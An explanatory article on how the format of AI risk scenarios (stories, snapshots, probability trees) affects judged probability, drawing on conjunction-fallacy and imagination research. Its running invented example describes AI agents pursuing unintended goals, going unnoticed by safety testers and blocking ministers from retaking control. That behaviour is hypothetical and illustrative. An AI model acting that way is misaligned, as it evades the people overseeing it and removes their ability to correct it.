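# Does the format of an AI risk scenario change how plausible readers judge it?

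## Stories, snapshots and probability trees

An AI risk scenario describes a possible future in which artificial intelligence (AI) causes serious harm, such as the loss of human control over governments or human extinction. Researchers and journalists publish these scenarios to warn people, to help officials prepare, and sometimes to put a forecast on record. Nothing comparable has ever happened, so readers have little against which to check their sense of how likely the harm is. The way an author arranges the material may therefore sway them, along with the evidence.

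A scenario's *format* is the way its author presents a possible future, as distinct from what the author says will happen. The author can tell the future as a series of events, describe only the state of the world at the end, or divide what might happen into branches and give each a probability. Evidence that the format changes readers' judgements would not show whether it makes those judgements more accurate.

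Futures researchers have long distinguished a series of events from an end state. In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener used "scenario" only for a course of events and called final states "images of the future", according to Goeminne and Mutombo's *The field of scenarios*. In *An updated scenario typology* (2003), Van Notten, Rotmans and colleagues examined about 70 scenario studies and found the same division. They compared "chain" scenarios to films, and "snapshot" scenarios, which leave the preceding events implicit, to photographs.

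### One future in three formats

This invented example concerns a future in which AI systems have taken control from governments by the end of 2035. Its figures are also invented and represent the beliefs of one imaginary reader.

A *causal-chain story* tells a scenario as a sequence of events, each leading to the next, ending in an outcome:

> By 2030 governments have put AI agents in charge of their budgets, power grids and cyber-defences, because rival states that do so move faster. The agents pursue goals their developers never intended, and the safety testers fail to notice. When ministers try to take back control, the agents block them, and by the end of 2035 no government can overrule the agents.

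*AI 2027*, a scenario of this kind by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, through dated periods that begin in mid-2025. They wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. Later they added a more hopeful ending that starts from roughly the same premises. They wanted to be concrete and quantitative, and they acknowledge that this meant depicting only one of many possible futures.

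An *endpoint snapshot* describes the outcome alone, without the events that lead to it:

> It is the end of 2035. AI systems now control public money, the police and the armed forces, and no government can take that control back.

*Here's how AI could kill us all* (Axios, 2026) defines p(doom) as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. This describes the scenario in a very brief snapshot. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, puts the figure at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, thinks doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Some people who quote a p(doom) mean human extinction, and others mean the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society, so two people who disagree about the number may be judging different outcomes.

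A *probability tree* is a diagram or list that divides the future into branches or steps and gives each a probability:

> The chance that AI systems take control from governments by the end of 2035 is 8%. That includes 3% for the story of the handover and the blocked ministers, 2% for a coup by a small group that then loses control of its own AI systems, and 1% for a slow drift of decisions to obedient machines until no official knows how to take them back. All other ways make up the remaining 2%.

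The *catch-all branch*, labelled "all other ways", covers routes that nobody has listed. The named routes resemble ones that researchers discuss. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) treat misaligned AI, harmful human use, organisational failure and competitive deployment as separate ways a catastrophe could begin, and add that people could also lose their influence gradually, with no acute disaster at the start.

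### Where the figures come from

The 3% comes from multiplying three probabilities, one for each step of the story. The imaginary reader gives the handover by 2030 a probability of 0.5. If the handover happens, the chance that the agents pursue unintended goals without the testers noticing is 0.3. If both happen, the chance that the agents block the ministers and hold control by the end of 2035 is 0.2. The last two are *conditional probabilities*, meaning the chance of one event given that another has happened.

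Out of 1,000 equally likely possible futures, the handover happens in 500. In 150 of those 500, the agents also pursue unintended goals and the testers miss it. In 30 of those 150, the agents take control, so the chance of the whole story is 30 in 1,000, or 3%. The 0.2 for the last step applies only to the 150 futures in which the earlier steps have happened. A reader who took it for the chance of the whole story would overstate that chance almost sevenfold.

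| Route to AI control by the end of 2035 | Futures out of 1,000 | Invented probability |
|---|---|---|
| Handover, unnoticed goals, blocked ministers (0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2) | 30 | 3% |
| Coup by a small group that loses control of its AI systems | 20 | 2% |
| Slow drift of decisions to obedient machines | 10 | 1% |
| All other ways (catch-all branch) | 20 | 2% |
| Any route at all | 80 | 8% |

The probabilities of the routes add up to 8% because each future appears in only one row. If one future could count as both a coup and a slow drift, the sum would count it twice. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) illustrates this kind of addition with two dice, where the chances of the three ways to roll a ten add up to the total chance of a ten.

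The 8% is the *outcome probability*, the chance that the outcome happens by any route. The 3% is the *story probability*, the chance that every event in one particular story happens. This reader should answer 3% when asked how likely the story is and 8% when asked how likely the snapshot is. The tree shows both numbers and the 5-point difference between them. We should therefore expect the same reader to give a lower figure for a story than for a snapshot.

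Growiec and Prettner, two economists, have drawn a tree of this sort for AI takeover. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask four questions in order. Will AI arrive that does every economically valuable task better than people (probability p₁)? If so, will it take over the most important decisions (p₂)? If it does, will its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start (p₃)? And if its goals start out right, will it fail to correct them when circumstances change (p₄)? Two paths through these questions end in human extinction or permanent disempowerment, and the authors add them:

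p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

A forecaster who sets all four probabilities at 0.5 gets 12.5% and 6.25% for the two paths, about 19% in total. One who sets p₁ at 1, p₂ and p₃ at 0.3 and p₄ at 0.5 gets 9% and 10.5%, about 20% in total. Someone who saw only the totals would think that the two nearly agreed. The branches show that the first is undecided at each step, while the second is certain that the technology will come and expects people to keep control of it. Growiec and Prettner chose such values to match totals that well-known people have stated publicly, and they warn against attributing the separate values to those people.

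Their tree also shows how much an author decides before assigning any probabilities. Growiec and Prettner include no catch-all branch and leave out accidents and deliberate misuse, so they say the total risk is higher than the tree shows. They also go directly from a takeover by misaligned AI to doom, which amounts to giving that last step a probability of 1. Sienicki and Sienicki put several more steps between an AI failure and an existential outcome, including the spread of the damage, failed attempts to intervene and failure to recover. They ask for a separate argument at each step, so an author who followed them would have more probabilities to defend.

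### Why a story cannot be likelier than its outcome

The 3% in the example could never exceed the 8%, whatever figures the reader had chosen for the steps. This follows from the *conjunction rule*. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(B).

The probability that events A and B both happen is at most the probability that B happens, because every future with both is also a future with B. Let B be AI control by the end of 2035, and let A be the handover and the unnoticed goals. All 30 futures in which the story happens are then among the 80 in which AI is in control by the end of 2035. The two numbers would be equal only if the story were the only route to that outcome.

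The rule holds whether A causes B, makes it more likely or has nothing to do with it, and Tversky and Kahneman stress that it holds for any assignment of probabilities. It applies to every detail an author adds. Suppose the story also said that the handover began after a cyberattack on a European power grid, and that this happens in half of the story's 30 futures. The story probability would drop to 1.5%, while the outcome probability would stay at 8%. A snapshot can also become less probable if its author adds to the outcome, for example by saying that the machines rule from a single data centre in Texas.

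Details can nonetheless make a story more convincing. In experiments that included forecasts, Tversky and Kahneman found that people sometimes judged two events together to be more probable than one of them alone. They called this error the *conjunction fallacy*.

### Three ways a format can mislead

A format can lead readers to give estimates that contradict one another. Somebody who gives the handover story a 10% chance and AI control by any route an 8% chance has broken the conjunction rule, because the story is one of those routes. Researchers on judgement call a person's estimates *coherent* when they are consistent with logic and the laws of probability. Coherence can be tested before 2035 because the test needs only the person's own answers.

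Estimates can also be inaccurate, which is a failure of *correspondence*, the agreement of judgements with what actually happens. A reader who gives the story 30% and the outcome 80% is coherent but may be very wrong. Testing correspondence requires many events that have already resolved, since a single takeover or its absence would not show whether 8% had been a sensible figure. There is also no single correct figure for everybody in advance. Tversky and Kahneman point out that people with different knowledge must be free to assign different probabilities to the same event.

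*How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) reports that most earlier studies found only weak connections between coherence (whether judgments are consistent with each other) and correspondence (whether they are accurate). But when researchers combined many people's forecasts and gave more weight to those who did well on coherence tasks, some combined forecasts were over 30% more accurate than a simple average. Mellers and colleagues also found that "superforecasters", the top 2% of entrants in large tournaments on world politics, matched or beat ordinary forecasters and students on coherence. Contradictory estimates are therefore only a weak reason to doubt a reader's accuracy. Adding up the branches of a probability tree removes contradictions between the parts and the total, but every figure in the branches may still be inaccurate.

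Readers may also misunderstand what the author claimed. The year in the title of *AI 2027* was its authors' *modal year*, the single most likely year, for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most mental work). Their *median year*, by which they thought it as likely as not to have arrived, was somewhat later. A forecaster may put 15% on 2027 and less on any other year, for example, and still think the event more likely to come after 2028 than before it. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, objected to articles in the Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror that implied the group had been confident of 2027. The group had already added a note on this to the scenario's foreword in November 2025. Its next scenario, *AI 2040*, also works through events step by step, but its authors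 call it a recommendation, not a prediction. A reader who took it for a forecast would be wrong about what they believe, even if that reader handled probabilities carefully.

Readers can seem to contradict themselves when they have only misunderstood the question. In one early study by Tversky and Kahneman, most people said that a description was more likely to fit a physical education teacher than a teacher. That is an error if "teacher" covers all teachers, but Tversky and Kahneman concede that their respondents may have taken the word to exclude those who teach physical education. The same could happen with AI scenarios. Suppose a reader gives the handover story a 6% chance and all other routes to AI control by 2035 a combined 5%. Asked about "AI control by 2035" straight after the story, the reader may take the phrase to mean control by some other route and answer 5%. The two answers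 look inconsistent, but the reader believes the outcome has an 11% chance. A similar problem arises if the researcher wants a probability but readers rate plausibility, meaning how well the story fits what they already think possible. Experiments can test whether readers distinguish the two.

### When a changed estimate is no mistake

A reader who changes an estimate after seeing a story isn't necessarily making a mistake, because the story may describe a route the reader hadn't thought of. Suppose a reader has considered the coup, the slow drift and a vague remainder of other routes, and puts the probability of the outcome at 5%. The reader then sees the handover story for the first time, finds it believable, gives it 3% and raises the total to 8%. Tversky and Kahneman object to using scenarios as the main way to assess probabilities, but they grant that scenarios can stimulate the imagination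 and establish that an outcome is feasible.

The same reasoning complicates comparisons between different people. Suppose a reader put the outcome at 2% before reading the story, and afterwards puts the story at 3% and the outcome at 5%. The story's figure is now higher than the outcome's original figure, but the reader has contradicted nothing, because they have since revised that original figure. If one group judges the story, another judges the snapshot, and the story receives higher numbers, the second group may simply have overlooked the handover. Its estimates would then be too low, and the story's readers could be more accurate. The gap still shows that people did not search thoroughly for routes of their own.

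Stories can lower estimates too. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that painting the whole picture can make a possibility seem more or less likely. A reader who follows the handover story closely might decide that ministers could cut the agents' power in almost every case, and reduce the last conditional probability from 0.2 to 0.05. The story probability would fall from 3% to 0.75%, and the outcome probability from 8% to 5.75%. Whether the estimate rises or falls, the reader has learned something relevant to the outcome, either a route to it or an obstacle. If the author adds only the ministers' names and the weather that day, the reader has good reason to lower the story probability but none to raise the outcome probability.

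## Why adding a cause can make an outcome seem likelier

In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that both this and a Soviet invasion of Poland would happen that year. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events.

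Together, the two groups' forecasts violated the conjunction rule, because a break that comes with an invasion is still a break. No individual forecaster violated it, because each saw only one version.

### The forecasting experiments

Tversky and Kahneman had tried the same design three months earlier on 245 students at the University of British Columbia. Half judged the chance of a flood in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and the other half judged the chance of a California earthquake causing such a flood. In all these problems, people chose from nine probability categories, from less than 0.01% to 50% or more. The averages are geometric means, which are less affected by a few very high answers than ordinary averages are.

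| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Who judged | Outcome alone | Cause and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet diplomatic break | Soviet invasion of Poland | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| Flood that drowns over 1,000 people | California earthquake | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| 30% fall in US oil consumption | Dramatic rise in oil prices | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |

The gaps are all under one percentage point, but for a rare disaster the ratio matters more, since a threefold difference in probability means a threefold difference in expected deaths. The ratios also understate how far apart the groups were. Raising the estimate for a break in relations to 0.47% would make the averages equal, but that would imply that relations could break down only alongside an invasion of Poland. If the forecasters thought half of all possible breaks would involve an invasion, their estimate for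 a break should have been 0.94%, nearly seven times what they gave.

A motive can work like a cause. Tversky and Kahneman had 171 students rank statements about a Mr P., a businessman with a smuggling conviction who was under police investigation. One list said that he had killed an employee, and the other added that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police. The motive excludes killings from revenge or in self-defence, so it can only lower the probability. Yet 50% of the students who saw the motive ranked the killing as more likely than Mr P. being a drug addict, compared with 23% of those who didn't.

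From several problems of this type, they concluded that a motive or cause raises estimates when it explains the event well, seems fairly likely in itself and would not have come to mind unprompted. They suspect the oil effect was modest because anyone who imagines a sharp fall in consumption already thinks of higher prices. If so, an AI story would raise estimates most when its causes are believable but new to the reader.

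### How the cause raises the estimate

Tversky and Kahneman trace the effect to something people do without trying. On meeting a possible cause and its effect, people judge how strongly the one would produce the other. The forecasters, on this account, considered how readily an invasion of Poland would lead to a diplomatic break. Their answer was a conditional probability, the chance of a break given an invasion. The question called for the chance of both:

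P(invasion and break) = P(invasion) × P(break | invasion).

The conditional probability is never lower than the chance of both, and it is far higher when the cause is unlikely. Tversky and Kahneman propose that the conditional estimate acts as an *anchor*, a number already in mind that pulls the final answer towards itself. They do not think people knowingly answer the wrong question. They compare the effect to a picture in which two objects take up the same space. The object that seems farther away looks larger on the page, even to viewers who know the difference between size in the picture and size in the world.

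The same pull could affect the imaginary reader, whose own figures make the handover story 3% likely. By the closing scene, that reader has been taking the handover and the unnoticed goals for granted and is wondering only whether the agents will win. The reader puts that chance at 20% and, if gripped by the scene, may give something near 20% for the whole story. Even a pull of a third of the way from 3% to 20% would produce an answer of about 9%, above the 8% that the same reader gives to AI control by any route.

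Better writing could widen the gap between the anchor and the story's probability. Suppose the author explains the agents' methods so well that the reader raises the probability of the last step, which is the anchor, from 20% to 80%. The story's probability should then rise from 3% to 12%.

### Evidence for the causal link

The clearest evidence comes from an experiment that removed the link between cause and outcome. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students about a Mr F., picked at random from a health survey of men in British Columbia. They asked which was more probable, that Mr F. had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. 58% wrongly chose the longer statement. For 90 other students, they changed the longer statement to say that Mr F. had had a heart attack and Mr G., an unrelated man, was over 55. The error rate fell to 29%. The probabilities of being over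 55 and of having had a heart attack were the same in both versions, so the connection between age and heart attacks must have caused much of the error, though not all of it.

Another version of the survey supports the idea of an anchor. Of 147 students, 65% gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had one at any age. On average, the students who made this error estimated that 45% of men were over 55 and had had a heart attack. When Tversky and Kahneman asked 55 different students how many of the men over 55 had had a heart attack, the average answer was 59%. Students who had mistaken the first question for the second should also have answered about 59%, so 45% looks like an estimate pulled part of the way toward that figure. The 45% could also be an average across students who misread the question and students who made some other reasoning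 error.

People might instead average the probabilities of the separate events, so that adding a likely detail makes an unlikely event seem likelier. But an average of two probabilities can't be higher than both. Tversky and Kahneman asked 96 Stanford students about a runner whose best mile was 4 minutes 6 seconds, and 48% ranked "a fast second half-mile and a mile under 4 minutes" above each of those events alone. Averaging cannot explain that ranking, though Tversky and Kahneman allow that it may explain some other errors.

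A detail can have this effect without being a cause. In their best-known problem, Linda is a single, outspoken woman of 31 who studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Of 142 students, 85% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. Being active in the feminist movement fits Linda's description but has no causal connection with working in a bank.

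In *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?*, the psychologist Katya Tentori offers an explanation that covers both kinds of case. She argues that people respond much more to how strongly the other information supports the added detail than to how probable the detail is. In experiments she and colleagues published in 2013, most people thought a Swiss person was more likely to have a driving licence than to be able to ski, but saw being Swiss as better evidence for skiing. Among those who then committed the fallacy, 79% chose "Swiss and can ski" as the most probable description and 21% chose "Swiss and has a driving licence".

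In the handover story, this would mean that dull, near-certain details, such as ministers holding a press conference, add little to the story's appeal. It is far less certain that the ministers would be blocked, but the earlier steps support it, and details with that kind of support misled people in Tentori's experiments.

### What reduces the error

Tversky and Kahneman tried two small changes to the health survey, separately and together. One was to ask students to estimate how many of the men were over 55 before estimating how many were over 55 and had had a heart attack. The other was to replace percentages with counts, asking students to imagine 100 men and say how many belonged in each group. The table gives the share of students who broke the conjunction rule.

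| | No estimate of the over-55s first | Estimate of the over-55s first |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 65% | 31% |
| Counts out of 100 men | 25% | 11% |

Tversky and Kahneman think counting helps because people can picture the men and then see that the older heart-attack patients are some of the heart-attack patients. Someone writing an AI scenario could copy both changes by asking readers to estimate first how many of 1,000 possible futures include the handover, and then how many include the whole story.

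The drop from 65% to 11% probably won't carry over unchanged. The survey was about real men whom a researcher could count, while the 1,000 futures are imaginary. Every student also judged both the heart attacks and the combination, which gave them a chance to notice a contradiction.

### Did people misread the question?

Some psychologists think that many of these answers were sensible replies to a slightly different question. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, gave the Linda problem to 18 students in Munich, 15 of whom broke the conjunction rule. They then asked the students to explain the word "probability" to somebody who did not know it. Only 7 of the 39 explanations were mathematical, and the most common was "possibility". When the students picked meanings from a list, 8 of the 18 included "plausibility". Hertwig and Gigerenzer consider these non-mathematical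 readings reasonable. Somebody who describes Linda's character presumably wants listeners to use the description, which has little bearing on a question about the sizes of groups.

Hertwig and Gigerenzer then asked 20 students to estimate how many of 200 women like Linda were bank tellers, and how many were bank tellers and active feminists. None broke the rule, though 3 of 23 did in a repeat. Next, they kept the 200 women but asked for the probability that Linda, chosen from them at random, was a bank teller. This time 16 of 24 broke the rule, so the word "probability" seems to matter even when there is a group to count.

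Other comparisons of this kind gave mixed results. Hertwig and Gigerenzer report that Klaus Fiedler found 73% violations with probability questions and 23% with frequency questions across seven problems in 1988, while Jones and colleagues found 85% and 81% in 1995. Hertwig and Gigerenzer attribute the discrepancy to differences in wording. They also estimate that nearly half of the usual improvement on the Linda problem comes from asking people for numbers instead of rankings.

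The word "and" is also ambiguous. Somebody who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party invites everyone in either group, so "bank tellers and feminists" could mean all the bank tellers plus all the feminists. "And" can also suggest that one event leads to another. Hertwig, Benz and Krauss (2008) made this objection at length in *The conjunction fallacy and the many meanings of and*. Tentori and Crupi (2011) disputed it in *On the conjunction fallacy and the meaning of and, yet again*.

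Tversky and Kahneman anticipated some of these readings. To avoid the word "probable", they offered students $25 if a chosen sequence of colours turned up during 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One sequence was red, green, red, red, red. Another added a green at the front, so it could never appear without the shorter one. Of the students who played for real money, 65% bet on the longer sequence, which had a more typical share of greens. Hertwig and Gigerenzer reply that students may have thought they were betting on the numbers of reds and greens in any order, which would make the longer sequence the better bet.

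Tversky and Kahneman asked 93 people in 1980 about a Wimbledon final, and 72% thought Bjorn Borg was more likely to lose the first set but win the match than to lose the first set. To check how people read these descriptions, they showed 56 others possible set-by-set results and asked which ones matched each description. Nearly all took "lose the first set" to include matches that Borg went on to win. They also tested 103 physicians on lists of symptoms. In direct comparisons, an average of 91% ranked a rare symptom together with a common one as more likely than the rare one alone. Sixty of the 62 physicians they asked had understood that a patient could have other symptoms too.

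More recent studies have offered participants bets on future events, in one case with a written reminder that both events had to happen for the bet to pay. Tentori reports that error rates were lower than in the original problems, but most participants still made the error. She concludes that, given a suitable scenario, people can still make it in more than half of their judgements even when the problems are carefully worded.

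Two misreadings seem unlikely for the diplomatic forecasts. The forecasters chose percentages, so they were less likely to read the question as asking what was plausible. They also never saw the break listed beside the invasion, so they had no reason to take "a break" to mean "a break without an invasion". But some may have read the question as "if the Soviet Union invades Poland, how likely is a break?" If one forecaster in five did so and answered 50%, while the rest answered 0.14%, the geometric mean would be 0.45%, which would account for almost the whole reported effect. Tversky and Kahneman tested for this reading in the health survey but report no such test among the forecasters.

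Researchers could avoid some of this ambiguity by asking readers of AI scenarios how many of 1,000 futures would contain every event in the story.

### Readers who see only one version

The Istanbul study was an *indirect test*, meaning each person saw only one version. Tversky and Kahneman think such tests are closer to everyday reasoning, because a doctor or political analyst usually considers one event at a time and isn't prompted to look for a contradiction. Readers of a published scenario are in the same position. Someone who finishes *AI 2027* has read one long story and usually hasn't been asked how likely the same ending would be, however it came about.

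Knowledge of statistics helps much less when readers see only one of the two statements. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% rated "bank teller and feminist" above "bank teller" when they saw both, compared with 82% of undergraduates. When separate groups saw the two statements, doctoral students in decision science ranked them much as beginners did. The physicians' rankings were also about the same whether they saw one version or both. An AI researcher who reads a story about AI may know the conjunction rule well but have no second statement to compare the story with.

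Asking for counts also helps much less when separate groups make the two estimates. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, describe a 1996 experiment by Kahneman and Tversky on women like Linda. Most people who estimated the numbers of both bank tellers and feminist bank tellers followed the rule that the second number can't be larger than the first. When separate groups made the two estimates, the average was higher for feminist bank tellers than for bank tellers. Gigerenzer (1996), in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, replied to Kahneman and Tversky that he had never claimed that counts remove every such error, and that his models predict when frequency judgements are sound and when they are not.

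Hertwig and Kahneman then designed experiments together, with Mellers as arbiter, to settle whether ambiguity in "and" explained the 1996 result. Each person estimated how many of 100 women like Linda fitted one target description. Some saw "bank tellers and feminists", and others saw "bank tellers and are feminists", which Hertwig thought nobody would read as two groups added together. The experimenters also varied how many unrelated descriptions, such as high school teachers, each person judged.

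Two decades later, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) registered their plans in advance and repeated the test online with 1,032 people in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*.

| Study | Unrelated descriptions | Bank tellers | "Bank tellers and feminists" | "Bank tellers and are feminists" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001, experiment 1 | One | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
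| 2001, experiment 2 | None | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| 2001, experiment 3 | Five | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |
| 2021 replication | None | 9.9 | 18.8 | 19.6 |

Experiment 2 surprised Kahneman because the clearer phrase produced no error when people judged it alone. He suggested that people read a single description carefully but compare several quickly. Hertwig thought that ambiguity explained this experiment but mattered less in the other two. The replication, which also had no unrelated descriptions, found the error with both phrases and no meaningful difference between them. That counts against the idea that people make the error because they misread "and", at least for Linda.

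The result was different for a second character, James, the rebellious, artistic son of bohemian parents. People estimated how many men like him were Republicans, or how many were both Republicans and artists. Chandrashekar and colleagues found an average of 18.4 for Republicans and 15.2 for Republicans and artists, so the combined category correctly received the lower average. They suggest that James seemed less typical of an artist than Linda did of a feminist. FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in an online record of replications, accordingly lists the outcome as mixed. Adding a detail does not always raise an estimate, so adding a poorly fitting cause to an AI scenario might not make its outcome seem likelier.

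Hertwig also distrusts conclusions drawn from comparing separate groups, which he says can be absurd. He cites a paper by Michael Birnbaum on how such a design can appear to show that 9 is greater than 221. People judge a number's size by comparing it with something, and what they compare it with may depend on the number their group sees. A percentage has a fixed meaning, so the forecasting results are less open to this objection, but forecasters may still differ in what they count as a high percentage for a diplomatic crisis.

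### How far this counts against detailed forecasts

In *Burdensome Details* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, draws a general warning about futurists from the Istanbul result. The forecasters could not compare the two questions, so he looks for a rule that works when people see only one. He wants people to be alarmed by the word "and", to treat every added detail as a burden, to cut their estimate by a factor of at least four, and to ask how anybody knows each detail. Given a story about a nanotechnology war that begins when China refuses an arms-control agreement, he asks why it should be China. He adds that evidence for one part of a package of claims does not support the rest.

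This is good advice about the probability of a whole story, which falls with every added detail. The evidence for a factor of four is weaker. The two averages for the diplomatic break differed by a factor of 3.4, but those for the oil and flood problems differed by 1.6 and 1.4. A fixed cut would also make correct estimates too low. The reader who multiplied three steps and got 3% would cut it to 0.75%, while one who answered 20% would cut it to 5%, which is still too high.

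The experiment also does not show that the forecasters who saw the invasion were the ones who erred. Tversky and Kahneman say only that people overestimate the probabilities of events that seem typical or come easily to mind, underestimate those of other events, or do both. A commenter on Yudkowsky's earlier post *Conjunction Fallacy* makes the same point about the congress. A forecaster who learned that extra detail raises estimates would still not know whether the high figure or the low one was wrong. The forecasters who saw only the break may have forgotten about Poland and set their figure too low. Neither event happened in 1983, but that does not settle which group erred, because both had given very low estimates.

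Yudkowsky also recommends that forecasters think of possible reasons for a break, since the question covers a break for any reason. That would probably raise the lower estimate, whereas his penalty would reduce the higher one, and either change could make the numbers consistent. The reader who gives the handover story 10% and AI control by any route 8% might, for example, assign 5 percentage points of that 8% to the other routes. The reader could check the steps of the story, cut it to 3% and leave the outcome at 8%. If the steps justify 10%, the reader should instead raise the outcome to 15%. Choosing between these corrections requires evidence about the handover, the agents' goals and the ministers.

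One of the Linda experiments separates the effect of mentioning a detail from that of asserting it. Tversky and Kahneman had different people rate how likely one of three statements was, on a scale from 1 to 9. "Bank teller" averaged 3.3, "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" 3.9, and "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" 4.5. Half of the rise therefore came from mentioning feminism without requiring Linda to be a feminist. This looks like a mistake, because feminism is no reason to think that Linda works in a bank. In the diplomatic case, mentioning Poland could have been a useful reminder, but the experiment did not include a version that mentioned an invasion of Poland without asserting it, so we can't tell how much the reminder helped.

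A commenter on *Burdensome Details* objects that people who write detailed futures usually mean that something like this will happen, and give specifics because abstract claims are hard to grasp. A writer who means that should not lose credibility just because the exact story is improbable. Readers then need to know what the writer would count as "something like this". In the running example, if a coup that ends in AI control counts, the claim covers the coup's 20 futures as well as the story's 30. If any route counts, the claim is the 8% snapshot. The commenter concedes that some readers will mistake the fictional details for the claim itself.

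Tversky and Kahneman warn that they designed their problems to produce errors, so the error rates do not show how often people make such mistakes in ordinary life. They also point out a bias that can make the future look safer. People who judge by scenarios tend to think an outcome reached through a series of likely steps, such as a plan that succeeds, is likelier than an equally probable outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as a careful plan that fails. A story in which testers find the agents' unintended goals, developers retrain the agents and ministers take back control is also a chain of causes. If each of those three steps had a 90% chance given the ones before, the plan would fail about 27% of the time.

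## How reading or imagining a story changes expectations

People who imagine an event tend to think it more likely afterwards. This happens even with a single event, so the conjunction fallacy cannot be the cause. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory rated it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did. Both groups were forecasting the same election, so the exercise must have changed at least one group's estimates. Carter's win does not show that the students who imagined it had better judgment, because their higher estimates came from the task Carroll assigned them.

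In a second experiment, 93 students imagined either a good or a bad season for the previous year's champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but they did not predict a better win-loss record than the other group. Teams normally earn these invitations by winning, so the students had raised their forecast of a memorable event without raising their forecast of the wins needed to earn it.

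People who imagined committing a crime, winning a prize or catching a disease later thought such events more likely in their own lives, in experiments by Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982), with 206 students and 79 homeowners, and by Sherman and colleagues (1985). *Get Real* (Szpunar and Schacter, 2013) groups the two studies together.

*Imagine that!* (2015), a summary by psychology students at the University of Warwick on Propaganda for Change, describes a study in which researchers spoke to 79 homeowners at their front doors about a cable television service. They described its benefits to some and asked the others to imagine enjoying them. Homeowners who had imagined the service rated themselves more likely to subscribe, and 47.4% of them did so when the company contacted them weeks later, compared with 19.5% of the others. With so few homeowners, that gap amounts to about 11 households.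 The two groups did not differ significantly on whether they thought cable television would become popular.

The homeowners could make their own forecasts come true by subscribing, but no reader of an AI scenario can do that. The closer comparisons are therefore the forecast of cable's popularity, which imagining did not change, and the election forecast, which it did. One difference is that Carroll's students imagined the event they then forecast, while the homeowners imagined an evening in front of their own televisions. A story about one family living under AI control might therefore change a reader's forecast of a takeover less than a story about the takeover itself.

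### Why an imagined event seems likelier

Carroll attributes the effect to the *availability heuristic*, the habit of judging an event by how easily examples of it come to mind. Somebody who has just pictured Carter's victory can picture it again more easily. In both of Carroll's experiments, students who also explained why the event might happen gave the same forecasts as students who only imagined it, which suggests that picturing the event was enough to change their forecasts.

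Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed experiments of this kind and proposed a different mechanism. To imagine or explain something, people temporarily assume it is true and ask how well it accounts for the evidence. This assumption shapes how they frame the problem, interpret the evidence and search for information, so they give other possibilities too little attention.

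A reader who has just finished the handover story might see a news report that a finance ministry is using AI agents to check its budget. The report resembles the story's opening scene, but it is evidence for a handover only if it is more likely to appear when a handover is coming than when one isn't. If such a report has a 90% chance of appearing when a handover is coming by 2030 and an 80% chance when one isn't, it should raise the reader's estimate of a handover from 50% to about 53%. A reader who considers only how well the report fits the story ignores the chance of seeing it without a handover, and may raise the estimate much further.

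According to Koehler, this can happen even when people don't believe in the event. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) describes an experiment consistent with that claim, which Ross, Lepper and colleagues published in 1977. Participants read the case histories of psychiatric patients and explained in writing why a patient might later have, for example, committed suicide or contributed to the Peace Corps. They judged the event more likely even though they knew it was hypothetical. Readers may likewise come to see an AI scenario as more likely even when they know it is fiction.

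The two explanations predict different effects for stories that readers find hard to picture. If the effect depends on ease of imagining, such a story should make its ending seem little more likely, or even less likely. *Mental Simulation*, a review by Markman and Dyczewski of research on imagined pasts and futures, cites a 1985 study by Sherman and colleagues as finding that people judge outcomes relatively unlikely when they have trouble imagining them. On Koehler's account, a story that is hard to picture should still make its ending seem more likely, provided the reader goes along with it.

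Repetition and emotion also affect how plausible an imagined event seems. Szpunar and Schacter had 30 students imagine 90 encounters in their own futures, each involving a familiar person, place and object. The next day the students imagined half the encounters four times and the other half once, then rated the plausibility of each from 1 to 5.

| Type of encounter | Imagined once that day | Imagined four times that day |
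|---|---|---|
| Positive | 2.47 | 2.81 |
| Negative | 2.27 | 2.77 |
| Neutral | 2.66 | 2.79 |

The rise in plausibility ratings for neutral encounters was too small to distinguish from chance. Repetition raised the ratings for emotional encounters only to the level of the neutral ones. Students whose plausibility ratings rose most tended to report larger rises in emotional arousal, ease and detail, although the experimenters had told them not to add details. These correlations are only suggestive because the study had just 30 students.

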